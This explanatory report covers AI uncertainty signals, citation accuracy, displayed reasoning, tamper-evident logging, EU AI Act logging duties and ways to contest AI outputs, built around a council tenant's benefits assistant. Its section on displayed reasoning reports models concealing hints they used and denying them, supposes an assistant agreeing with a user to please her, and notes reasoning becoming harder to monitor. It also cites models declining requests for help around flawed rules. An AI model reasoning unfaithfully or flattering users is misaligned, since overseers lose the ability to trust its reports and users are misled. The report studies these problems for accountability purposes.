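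People trusted the system more when it removed doubtful passages or made them vague than when it left them unchanged. They did not think the answers were worse. These findings cover trust and perceived quality, so they do not establish that people made better decisions.

Some of the extra trust may have been justified, because removing false details makes an answer more accurate. But the experiment used human labels and vague versions that researchers had corrected by hand. A real system would sometimes delete a true detail and leave a false one, and readers might then trust the remaining text too much.

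The mark "[..]" is also more open than a vague sentence, because it shows the tenant that something is missing, so she can ask about it. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred deliberately vague replies to other refusals, but such replies similarly don't show that something has been left out. If the assistant is unsure whether the tenant must report her son's return within 14 or 30 days, "promptly" would be true but could cost her money. It would be better to give both deadlines, say which is doubtful and advise her to meet the earlier one.

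The table compares the forms of signal on which these experiments provide evidence.

| Signal | Main effect found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | Less agreement and higher accuracy (Kim and colleagues) | Lower willingness to use the system |
| High, medium or low label | Large accuracy gain when the label fits (Fregosi and colleagues) | People reject right advice with a low label |
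| Percentage, with feedback | People learn to correct it (Li and Steyvers) | Learning often fails if the signal is reversed |
| Score for the whole answer | Less confidence in one's own answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No accuracy gain |
| Highlighted words | More agreement in one study, less reliance on bad advice in another | No accuracy gain in either |
| Removed or vague passages | More trust (Do and Geyer) | Readers cannot check what they cannot see |

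### Why do the results conflict?

The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues used similar medical questions and an AI that was right half the time, but only the first found a gain in accuracy. Participants in the later experiment were more sceptical from the start. Without any signal, they agreed with the AI 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent in the earlier one. Many said they already knew that AI makes mistakes and checked its answers for that reason, so a warning gave them less new information. Participants in the later experiment were also better educated, on average, than the general public.

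The benefit of rejecting a wrong answer also depends on how many other answers are possible. If a warning persuades 100 people to reject a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, all 100 will then be right. With five options, only about 25 would be right if they guessed among the other four. Warnings that lead people to reject the same number of wrong answers can therefore raise accuracy much more on a medical quiz than on the LSAT. Most of the tenant's questions are more like the LSAT, since knowing that a payment estimate is wrong doesn't tell her the right amount.

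The source of the signal also limits what a study can show. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, Fregosi and colleagues staged labels that were either perfect or reversed, and Li and Steyvers generated highly informative figures. Experiments with staged confidence like these can show how people respond to a good signal, but not whether a model can supply one. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own uncorrected estimates, and some participants noticed that the estimates did not match the quality of the answers.

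Feedback may explain another difference. Li and Steyvers' participants learned the truth after every round, while participants in the other experiments did not. Without feedback, people have to judge a signal by how plausible it seems. Their confidence in their final answers may not alert them to mistakes either. Bo and colleagues found that in some contexts people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one.

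In nearly all of the experiments, the AI was deliberately made wrong about half the time so that researchers could observe enough reactions to errors. This makes caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI. People who become generally more suspicious of a system that is wrong half the time will often do better, but the same suspicion of an assistant that is usually right would lead them to reject many more right answers than wrong ones.

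### Will people stop noticing the warnings?

A provider that wants to avoid blame could hedge every answer. Critics of uncertainty signals argue that users would soon learn to ignore the hedges, including the few that mattered. Li and Steyvers' formula supports this prediction. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, a person who learns from experience should end up with a w near 0, meaning the signal no longer affects her. Anthropic's testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, although they were responding to approval requests rather than hedges.

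The fixed reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment had some effect even though it was the same every time, but each participant saw it only four times, which is too few to answer the objection. Bo and colleagues expect such a reminder to lose its effect with long use and to work best with new or occasional users. A tenant who applies for housing benefit once might notice it, but a benefits officer who reads it 40 times a day probably wouldn't.

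Assistants do better to hedge only the answers they doubt. Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers at 95 per cent confidence, three of them wrong, and 40 at 37.5 per cent, 25 of them wrong. If it hedges all 100, a user who checks the hedged answers finds errors in 28 per cent of them. If it hedges only the 40 doubtful ones, she finds errors in 62.5 per cent, so she learns to take its hedges seriously. She also learns that its unhedged answers are usually right.

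Selective hedging depends on a confidence estimate that separates good answers from bad ones. A provider without one cannot make its hedges more informative by hedging less often, because it would be choosing which answers to hedge almost at random.

### Can a signal replace checking?

The opposite worry is that people will take the signal too seriously and stop looking for other evidence, which is how Villavicencio and colleagues interpret the diagram's effect. Twelve people who saw the diagram said they had not verified answers, compared with five who saw a single score and four who saw shaded words. Some of them trusted the AI, while others thought it had already covered the important information.

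A reliable signal should save people from checking answers that are almost certainly right, so less checking isn't always a loss. The diagram did this to some extent. People who saw it searched the web on 15.7 per cent of the questions the AI got right and 33.9 per cent of those it got wrong. The second figure is close to the overall rate of 34.2 per cent in the group with no signal, so most of the searches people skipped when they saw the diagram were on questions the AI got right. They were no more accurate than the group with no signal, but not clearly less accurate either.

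Hedges can also encourage people to check answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web on 34.1 per cent of questions with a hedged reply and 23.0 per cent of questions without one. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" may affect people differently from a diagram of arguments with scores because the hedge leaves them to find the answer, while the diagram looks as though someone has already examined the evidence.

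People who check an answer can still get it wrong. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they had searched the web carefully and were very confident in the results, but they got only half the questions right. A warning to the tenant would be more useful if it named the doubtful point and someone who could settle it. For example, the system could say, "I'm not sure how the council treats irregular shifts. A benefits officer can tell you."

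### When does a signal improve a decision?

An uncertainty signal helps only if it indicates more doubt about wrong answers than right ones, the user understands it as intended, and she can do something better than accept the answer. It must also shift her behavior in the right direction, which depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

Take the same 100 answers and suppose, as in the earlier example, that an adviser charges £30 to check one and catches 80 per cent of errors. If each error costs £100, the totals are:

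| Answers checked | Cost of checking | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| All 100 | £3,000 | £2,240 | −£760 |
| Only the 40 doubtful ones | £1,200 | £2,000 | +£800 |

Here the signal makes checking profitable when it would otherwise lose money. But if each error costs £5,000, checking all 100 answers gives a net gain of £109,000, compared with £98,800 for checking only the 40. The signal, though perfectly calibrated, then costs people £10,200 in total if it persuades them to skip the other 60 checks.

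A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is greater than £30 divided by 80 per cent of the loss. This threshold is 37.5 per cent for a £100 error and 0.75 per cent for a £5,000 one. A tenant with £5,000 at stake should therefore get an answer checked even when the assistant reports 99 per cent confidence. The council could show confidence figures for small matters but send every answer that could create a large debt to a benefits officer, who can use the figures to decide which to examine most closely.

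## What should an AI system leave on record?

To examine one of the assistant's answers, a benefits officer has to know what the tenant typed, what the assistant replied and which rules it was using that day. The tenant may need the same information if the council later asks her to repay money. Tracing an answer in this way depends on four kinds of record.

| Trace | Question it helps to answer | Can the user see it? | Can the deployer? | Can an outside auditor? |
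|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cited for a claim | What evidence supports this? | Yes, if the links work | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning displayed with the answer | How did the system justify this? | Often, sometimes only as a summary | Often, but not always in full | Only if someone saved it |
| Log of inputs, outputs, actions and model version | What happened? | Usually only the visible conversation | Yes, for its own service | On request |
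| Rules in force at the time | What should the system have done? | Only the published ones | Its own instructions and the published rules | On request |

These arrangements are common, but a contract or a law can change them. Codreanu asks for uneditable, timestamped records of prompts and outputs. Those records cover part of the third trace but omit the model version, the documents the assistant retrieved and the rules it was following. Codreanu's requirement also does not specify who may read the records. If the conversation disappears when the tenant closes her browser, the council has the only record of what the assistant told her, and she cannot use it unless the council lets her see it.

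### Do sources and explanations help people spot mistakes?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and source links, the two traces that users see while deciding what to believe. Their 308 American participants each answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Its replies came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT had written the explanations in advance, including persuasive ones for the wrong answers.

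| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. (Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.)

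When a reply had both an explanation and sources, the explanation cancelled most of the sources' benefit when the AI was wrong. People were therefore most accurate with sources alone in this experiment, at 52.6 per cent, against 51.5 per cent with both. But if people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, they would do better with both once the system was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, people would get 74 per cent right with both and 69 per cent with sources alone.

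An explanation can expose a mistake if it contradicts itself. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and readers would probably miss many such contradictions in a longer or more technical text.

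### How often does a citation support the claim?

The sources in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In ordinary use, an AI system may cite a source that does not exist, or a real one that does not support the claim. The second is harder to notice because the link opens and the page may look relevant. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real sources in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. The cited source supported the claim in 37.4 per cent of cases and partly supported it in 46.7 per cent. The other 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong paper.

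Studies disagree about how often the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages, fail to support what the summaries say. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0 per cent of the claims. About 4 per cent of all claims conflicted with the pages, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address the other 7 per cent.

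In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google that September. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8 per cent were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

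The health questions were long and often complicated, which probably explains part of the difference. The results also depend on the method of checking, so any single figure for citation accuracy is imprecise. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automatic checkers examined the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which summarises Reddit posts. One found 28.8 per cent unsupported and the other 11.0 per cent, but only 8.7 per cent were unsupported according to both.

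How often citations support the statements they accompany also depends heavily on the mode a product runs in. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.4 per cent of GPT-5's citations did so in ordinary web search, compared with 79.1 per cent in deep research mode, which searches for longer and writes a report. An LLM made these judgements and agreed only moderately with human raters. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark that gave 78 to 94 per cent.

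Citation rate is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8 per cent and was right 85.0 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro had a lower citation rate, 84.7 per cent, but was right more often, at 93.7 per cent. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported its statements and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. They also found that 17.6 per cent of overviews on high-risk questions had no sources, compared with 6.4 per cent on low-risk ones.

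Even when a cited source supports a claim, the model may have got the claim elsewhere. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that retrieves documents before answering and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), chatbots also base a substantial fraction of their claims on search results they retrieve but do not cite. The council should therefore record every document its assistant retrieved, as well as those it cited.

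Quoting the source would at least make checking quicker. If the assistant showed the council's rule on adult children next to its answer, the tenant could compare the two without opening another page, though she would still have to read carefully. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models backed clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, which fully supported 33.8 to 79.0 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. The quotations were seldom irrelevant and seldom contradicted the claim, but they often supported only part of it.

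### How often do people open the sources?

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1 per cent of their visits to pages with an Overview. The researchers could match only the first three sources, and they collected the pages in April, so they may have missed some clicks. And many searches are for trivial facts that nobody needs to check.

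People check sources more when accuracy is the point of the task, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked ChatGPT's references most, at a rate of about 12 per cent. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that researchers using an academic search tool opened a link in at least 15 per cent of one type of report. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source.

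When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source still answered most questions incorrectly. They got 37.0 per cent right, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but did not click. The links may account for only part of this difference, because careful people may click more.

When an AI system cites a council's rules in its answer to a tenant, the citation can help a benefits officer investigate the answer months later, even if the tenant never opens it. For that, the council needs a copy of the cited page as it was on the day of the answer, because a link to the current rules would be misleading if they had changed since.

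### Why displayed reasoning is a weak record

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and some products display these steps or a summary of them. A sound explanation of why an answer is right doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it, but it is easy to read the displayed steps as a record of that process. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine treated at least some of its responses as a description of how it had arrived at the answer.

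*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out what displayed reasoning would need in order to be a faithful record:

- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning determines the answer.
- *Completeness*: it includes everything in the user's prompt that affected the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing it would change the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which this happened often. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint while demonstrably using it. Similarly, the tenant might mention that she doesn't think her son counts,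 and the assistant might agree just to please her, then show three steps about the rules for adult children that don't mention her remark.

A model's written reasoning can also include steps it didn't need to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work showing that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A reader could study those later steps closely and learn nothing about why the model chose that answer.

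The same paper also cites more encouraging findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as it might for a long calculation. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than other models, although the study tested only one kind of hint. This improvement may not continue as models become more capable, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

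A benefits officer can use displayed reasoning as a lead. If one step puts the son's wages at zero, she can check whether the tenant ever gave a figure. But she cannot conclude that the son's age made no difference just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. To find out, she would have to ask the assistant the same question with a different age, several times, because its answers may vary even if the question stays the same. The test is only meaningful if she uses the same model, documents and settings as the tenant did, so she needs a log of them.

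### What belongs in the log?

For each exchange, the log should contain the time, the tenant's message, any data the assistant looked up, the documents it retrieved and its full reply, including any uncertainty signal. If the assistant took an action, such as submitting a form, the log should also contain the action and the approver's name. Filters and model switches need separate entries because the reply may not show them.

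A council should record the exact version of the model where the provider supplies one, along with the settings and the date. When OpenAI accidentally reduced the effort that GPT-5.2 Thinking put into its answers, the model's name stayed the same. A council that had recorded only the name could not have told which answers were affected without checking OpenAI's release notes. If the provider later withdraws the model, nobody will be able to repeat the test, but the original answer will still be in the log.

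The rules in force include the council's standing instructions to its assistant, the benefit rules the assistant was meant to apply and the provider's published rules for the model. Suppose the assistant told the tenant that she had 30 days to report her son's return. An officer who has only the conversation can see the advice but can't tell whether 30 days was the deadline at the time. The council could store each version of its rules and instructions once and put the version number in every log entry. It may not be able to do this for the provider's unpublished instructions, which an auditor would have to request from the provider.

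### How a tamper-evident log works

The council controls the log and may be at fault itself, so the tenant has reason to worry that somebody could alter the log. Engineers address this with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a different one. With a good function, there is no practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

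In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The four-character hashes in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenant writes that her son has moved back | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | Assistant replies that she need not report it | 3f9a | c71e |
| 3 | Tenant ends the conversation | c71e | 58b2 |

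Now suppose that the advice was wrong, and an employee changes entry 2 to "Assistant replies that she must report it".

1. The hash of the altered entry comes out as 0d46, which does not match the c71e in the log.
2. The employee replaces c71e with 0d46 in entry 2. But entry 3 still gives the hash of the previous entry as c71e.
3. He changes that to 0d46 as well. This alters entry 3, so its own hash becomes e935 instead of 58b2.
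4. He replaces 58b2 with e935, and the log is consistent again.

The chain alone therefore does not stop someone who can rewrite all of it, so the council also has to give the latest hash to somebody outside its control. If the assistant had emailed 58b2 to the tenant at the end of the conversation, an auditor could recalculate the chain, get e935 instead, and know that somebody had changed the log. The council could also send a hash to its auditor every evening, which would cover all of that day's conversations.

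A matching hash proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the earlier entries since the outsider received it. It does not prove that those entries were true, because the software may have recorded the wrong reply. It also does not prove that the log is complete, because the council may never have recorded a conversation, or may have deleted the newest entries before sending that evening's hash. "Tamper-evident" is more accurate than Codreanu's "immutable", since the method reveals changes but does not prevent them.

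### What will EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The records must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market.

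The EU AI Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs of its use must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not list the fields or require hash chains. A provider must give regulators access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request, but the logging articles do not give users the same access.

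These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as deciding eligibility for essential public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
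| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The tenant's British council is outside the EU, so the Act would not normally cover its assistant. A council inside the EU would probably have to comply if its assistant assessed claims, but perhaps not if it only explained the rules. Even where the Act applies, it requires logs to be kept for only six months. If the council discovered an overpayment a year after the conversation, it could already have lawfully deleted the log, and the tenant could no longer show that she had followed the assistant's advice.

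### Privacy, erasure and cost

Keeping logs for longer also has drawbacks. The log contains the tenant's income and perhaps details of her health, along with the wages of her son, who never used the assistant. Data protection law in the EU and Britain requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, for its erasure. Exceptions to erasure include data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The council could therefore probably keep the conversation behind a disputed payment, but it would struggle to justify keeping a question about opening hours for years.

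A common way to allow erasure when nobody may change the log is to keep the messages in an ordinary database and put only their hashes in the chain. If the council deletes a message, its hash stays in place and the rest of the chain can still be verified. But if the hash is plain, someone who suspects that the message was "My son earns £250 a week" can hash that sentence, then try £251 and so on until a match reveals the wording. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to each message before hashing it, and deletes the number along with the message.

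After that, the council can show that a message existed but not what it contained. If the son had the record of his wages erased, the tenant might lose her proof that she had declared them. The assistant could send the tenant her own copy of the conversation, with the sources, date, model version and latest hash, so that her evidence wouldn't depend on how long the council kept its log.

Logging may discourage the people who most need advice. A council tenant who suspects she has broken a rule may not ask about it if the council can search her questions for signs of fraud. The council could let staff open conversations only to investigate errors and disputes, and log each time they do. The tenant would still have to trust the council to keep to that restriction, unless an auditor checked.

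The main expense for a small deployer is likely to be staff time. Suppose that an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month and stores a megabyte for each, including copies of documents. The resulting 10 gigabytes a month would fit easily on a cheap memory stick. Reviewing 1 per cent of the conversations for ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours, and staff would also need time to answer requests for data and secure the log against theft. A small charity could buy logging from its provider instead, but the provider would then hold the evidence of its own model's mistakes. Sending each user a copy with a hash would reduce that problem at very little cost. The charity could focus its reviews on conversations that led to an action or a payment, and delete the rest sooner.

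## How can a person challenge an output or a refusal?

The tenant's copy of a conversation helps her only if someone will read it and can act on it. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) notes that most responsible AI frameworks do not explicitly include contestability, a person's ability to get a decision reviewed and changed. They tend to treat it as part of transparency or fairness, which leaves designers with little guidance.

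An organisation can offer explanations, human oversight and a complaints department without making its decisions contestable. Suppose a council uses an AI assistant to calculate a tenant's benefit, and the amount is wrong. The council may explain the calculation without correcting it. A benefits officer may check the assistant's work without hearing from the tenant. The complaints department may apologise for a delay and leave the amount unchanged.

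*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on contestability and draws five system features from it: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls for correcting or overriding a decision, explanations, requests for human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. The paper argues that contesting a decision takes an exchange of arguments, in which the affected person makes a case about her own circumstances and the organisation has to respond by explaining how it reached the decision and why it considers the decision right. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) points out that nobody has validated this framework and that it lacks examples practitioners could apply.

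### From a doubtful answer to a corrected claim

Suppose the assistant had answered the tenant's question about irregular shifts instead of abstaining. She writes that her son "got £400 last week". The assistant takes this as his usual wage and enters it on her claim, and the council cuts her benefit by £60 a week. In fact he averages £250 a week, for which the cut would be £40. (All the amounts are invented.)

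To challenge the cut, she first needs *notice* that an AI system supplied the figure. If the council doesn't mention this in its letter, she may assume an officer has looked at her son's payslips, and she will have less reason to doubt the result.

She also needs a reason specific enough to dispute. "A change in your household" would be true but too vague to challenge, whereas "your son's usual income of £400 a week" would let her see the mistake. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 58 people which of five types of explanation would best support a challenge to a loan decision. The most popular type, with 29 per cent of the choices, showed both how much each piece of information affected the decision and what changes would have led to a different result. For the tenant, that would mean telling her that the £400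 wage cut her benefit by £60 and a £250 wage would have cut it by £40.

*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that explanations should also cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system. A tenants' association objecting to the assistant as a whole would need this information, but the tenant can correct her claim without it.

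Next she needs to reach a person with the power to change the result. The letter gives her a direct number for a benefits officer, who sees in the log that she wrote "last week" and that the assistant retrieved no rule about irregular pay. The officer asks for her son's payslips and works out the average. An officer who saw only "£400" on a screen would probably confirm that figure. Alfrink and colleagues stress that a reviewer needs both the authority to change a decision and more information than the system supplied.

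A *deadline* matters because she loses £20 for every week of delay. If she notices the mistake after ten weeks and the officer takes two more to decide, she has lost £240. *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, one of Ranking Digital Rights' standards for judging technology companies, covers whether a company discloses its timeframe for appeals. It also covers whether the company discloses that the reviewer took no part in the original decision, that users can add information, and that they receive a reason for the outcome.

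The *remedy* is to correct the weekly amount and pay her the missing £240. Without that payment, she would still be behind with her rent even though her challenge had succeeded.

Finally, the council has to *correct the system*. It adds a rule on irregular wages to the assistant's documents and searches the log for other tenants whose claims contain the same mistake. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when an organisation skips this step. Facebook's software kept suspending Native American users because it flagged surnames such as Brown Eyes and Lone Hill as fake. Many of them appealed and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software went on suspending others. Facebook changed its process only after the users took the story to the press.

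| Missing element | What happens to the tenant's case |
|---|---|
| Notice | She assumes that an officer has checked the wage and accepts the cut |
| Specific reason | She suspects a mistake but cannot say what it is |
| Person with power | An adviser agrees with her but cannot alter the claim |
| Deadline | The case stays open while her rent arrears grow |
| Remedy | Future payments are right, but she never gets the £240 |
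| Correction of the system | The next tenant with irregular wages has the same problem |

The record helps with several of these steps. Without it, the officer could still correct the wage from the payslips, but could not tell whether the tenant had entered the wrong figure or the assistant had misread what she had entered. The council would therefore not know whether to change its assistant, its form or neither.

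### Challenging a refusal

A refusal can also be based on a mistake. Suppose the tenant's son moves out again on Friday, and the assistant still refuses to leave him off the form because of what she wrote on Monday. She can explain the change, and if the assistant refuses again, she can ask for an officer, who can check the facts and accept the form. The usual remedy for a wrong refusal is to give the user the help they were refused, and a person can often do that long before anyone changes the software.

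Users of a general chatbot rarely have anyone like the benefits officer to turn to. They can reword the request, try another system or click a thumbs-down button, but none of these obliges the provider to reply. A provider would struggle to review every disputed refusal by hand, and most refusals do the user little harm. More realistically, it could promise a human review when a refusal blocks something important, such as access to a paid account or a public service, and examine a random sample of the rest.

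A human reviewer who applies the same policy as the model will reach the same result. Pattison and colleagues found that models declined about three-quarters of requests for help getting around flawed rules. If the provider's policy requires such refusals, the challenge has to reach whoever writes the policy. The provider also needs to record disputes over the policy separately from disputes over how the model applied it.

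### Four escalation paths

The tenant's call to the benefits officer is an escalation from *user to human*. It depends on her noticing a problem, so it misses any error that looks plausible to her. The council should let tenants reach an officer at any point in the conversation, because a tenant who has to finish an automated questionnaire first may give up.

In a *system to human* escalation, the assistant passes a case to a person without being asked. It might do so when its confidence is low, when two of its documents conflict, or when a tenant mentions that she is about to be evicted. This can catch errors the tenant would never notice, but a confidence threshold misses wrong answers given with high confidence. In Sánchez's test with the relevant documents, a council that escalated only answers below 90 per cent confidence would have sent none of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes to an officer.

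The council cannot fix some faults itself, so it also needs a path from *deployer to provider*. An officer can add a missing benefit rule to the assistant's documents, but cannot repair a model that keeps treating one week's wage as a usual wage. The council would have to send the provider examples, with the model version and settings from its log. The contract should say how soon the provider must respond. It also needs to let the council switch off the affected function while the provider investigates, or officers might have to correct the same error every day.

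The last path runs from *provider to those affected*. In June 2026, OpenAI gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. The report came at least ten weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

Those dates point to separate problems. Better monitoring could help a provider discover an incident sooner, while a firm reporting deadline could shorten the time before it tells anyone. A report to a government reaches the public only if the government or the company passes it on. People whose records are in a health system may never have used the provider's products, so they have no chat window to object through. Someone has to tell them what happened, whether it involved their information and whom they can ask to put it right.

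### Do appeals make a process seem fairer?

Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people an account of Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had rejected an online loan application. The accounts varied in whether they explained the decision, whether a bank employee oversaw cases where the system had low confidence, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Depending on the version, Kim could not appeal, could object and give the original decision-maker more information, or could have a different person make a new decision using the same information.

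Participants rated *procedural fairness* (how fair the process seemed) and *informational fairness* (how well the bank had informed Kim). The right to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two forms of appeal. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for about 22 per cent of the corresponding variation.

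Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. This supports treating oversight and contestability separately, because people valued a chance to object but did not rate the bank's procedure as fairer when an employee checked doubtful cases. Ratings of procedural fairness predicted overall fairness much more strongly than ratings of informational fairness did (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27).

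In exploratory results, some ratings of Kim's voice and influence over the outcome stayed negative even with an appeal. Participants spent a few minutes reading about someone else's loan and never saw an appeal succeed or fail.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment in which people contested decisions to remove social media content. The experiment compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. None of the designs improved people's views of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control. In their appeals, people objected to the decision itself, but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

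Both results may be right. Kim's bank only offered an appeal, while the people in the moderation experiment had to write one. An appeal may seem fair until someone uses it and finds that it addresses only one of their objections. The settings also differ, since a loan applicant can point to a wrong income figure, but a user who thinks a platform should not police nudity in art disagrees with the rule itself.

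A later study found more support for involving people in the original decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rented out holiday homes, then surveyed 223 people about a municipality that looked for illegal rentals. Participants considered a human working with AI more able and more benevolent than a fully automated system. Higher perceived ability and integrity were associated with higher ratings of fairness. The employee in the loan experiment stepped in only when the system was unsure, which may have seemed too small a role to matter.

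A preference for human reviewers is weak evidence that their decisions are better. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people choose a human because they think they can influence one. In the paper's online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. The tenant may be right that an officer will listen to her, but an officer who is easier to persuade could also make worse decisions. In the loan experiment, exploratory results suggested that human oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased.

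### What a reversal rate can reveal

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within the American public scheme for older and disabled people, and they often require approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that the insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval that year. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed. The figures cover decisions by people as well as by software.

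It would be wrong to conclude that 82 per cent of the denials were mistakes. If a is the share of denials that people appeal, r is the share of appeals that succeed, and e is the unknown share of mistakes among the other denials, the share of all denials that were mistaken is:

a × r + (1 − a) × e

This assumes that every reversal corrects a mistake and that every failed appeal deserved to fail. In KFF's figures, 9.6 per cent of denials were reversed on appeal (0.117 × 0.817). This barely narrows the share of all denials that were mistaken, which could be anywhere from 9.6 per cent, if none of the unappealed denials were mistaken, to 97.9 per cent, if all of them were.

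People who appeal also differ from those who don't. TSPA's *User Appeals*, guidance from a professional association for people who moderate online platforms, notes that those who appeal usually believe sincerely that they broke no rule and care enough to make the effort. The reversal rate is therefore probably higher than the error rate among denials that nobody appealed. But some people with strong cases never appeal because they are ill, do not understand the denial letter or expect to lose. The size of the difference between the two rates is unknown.

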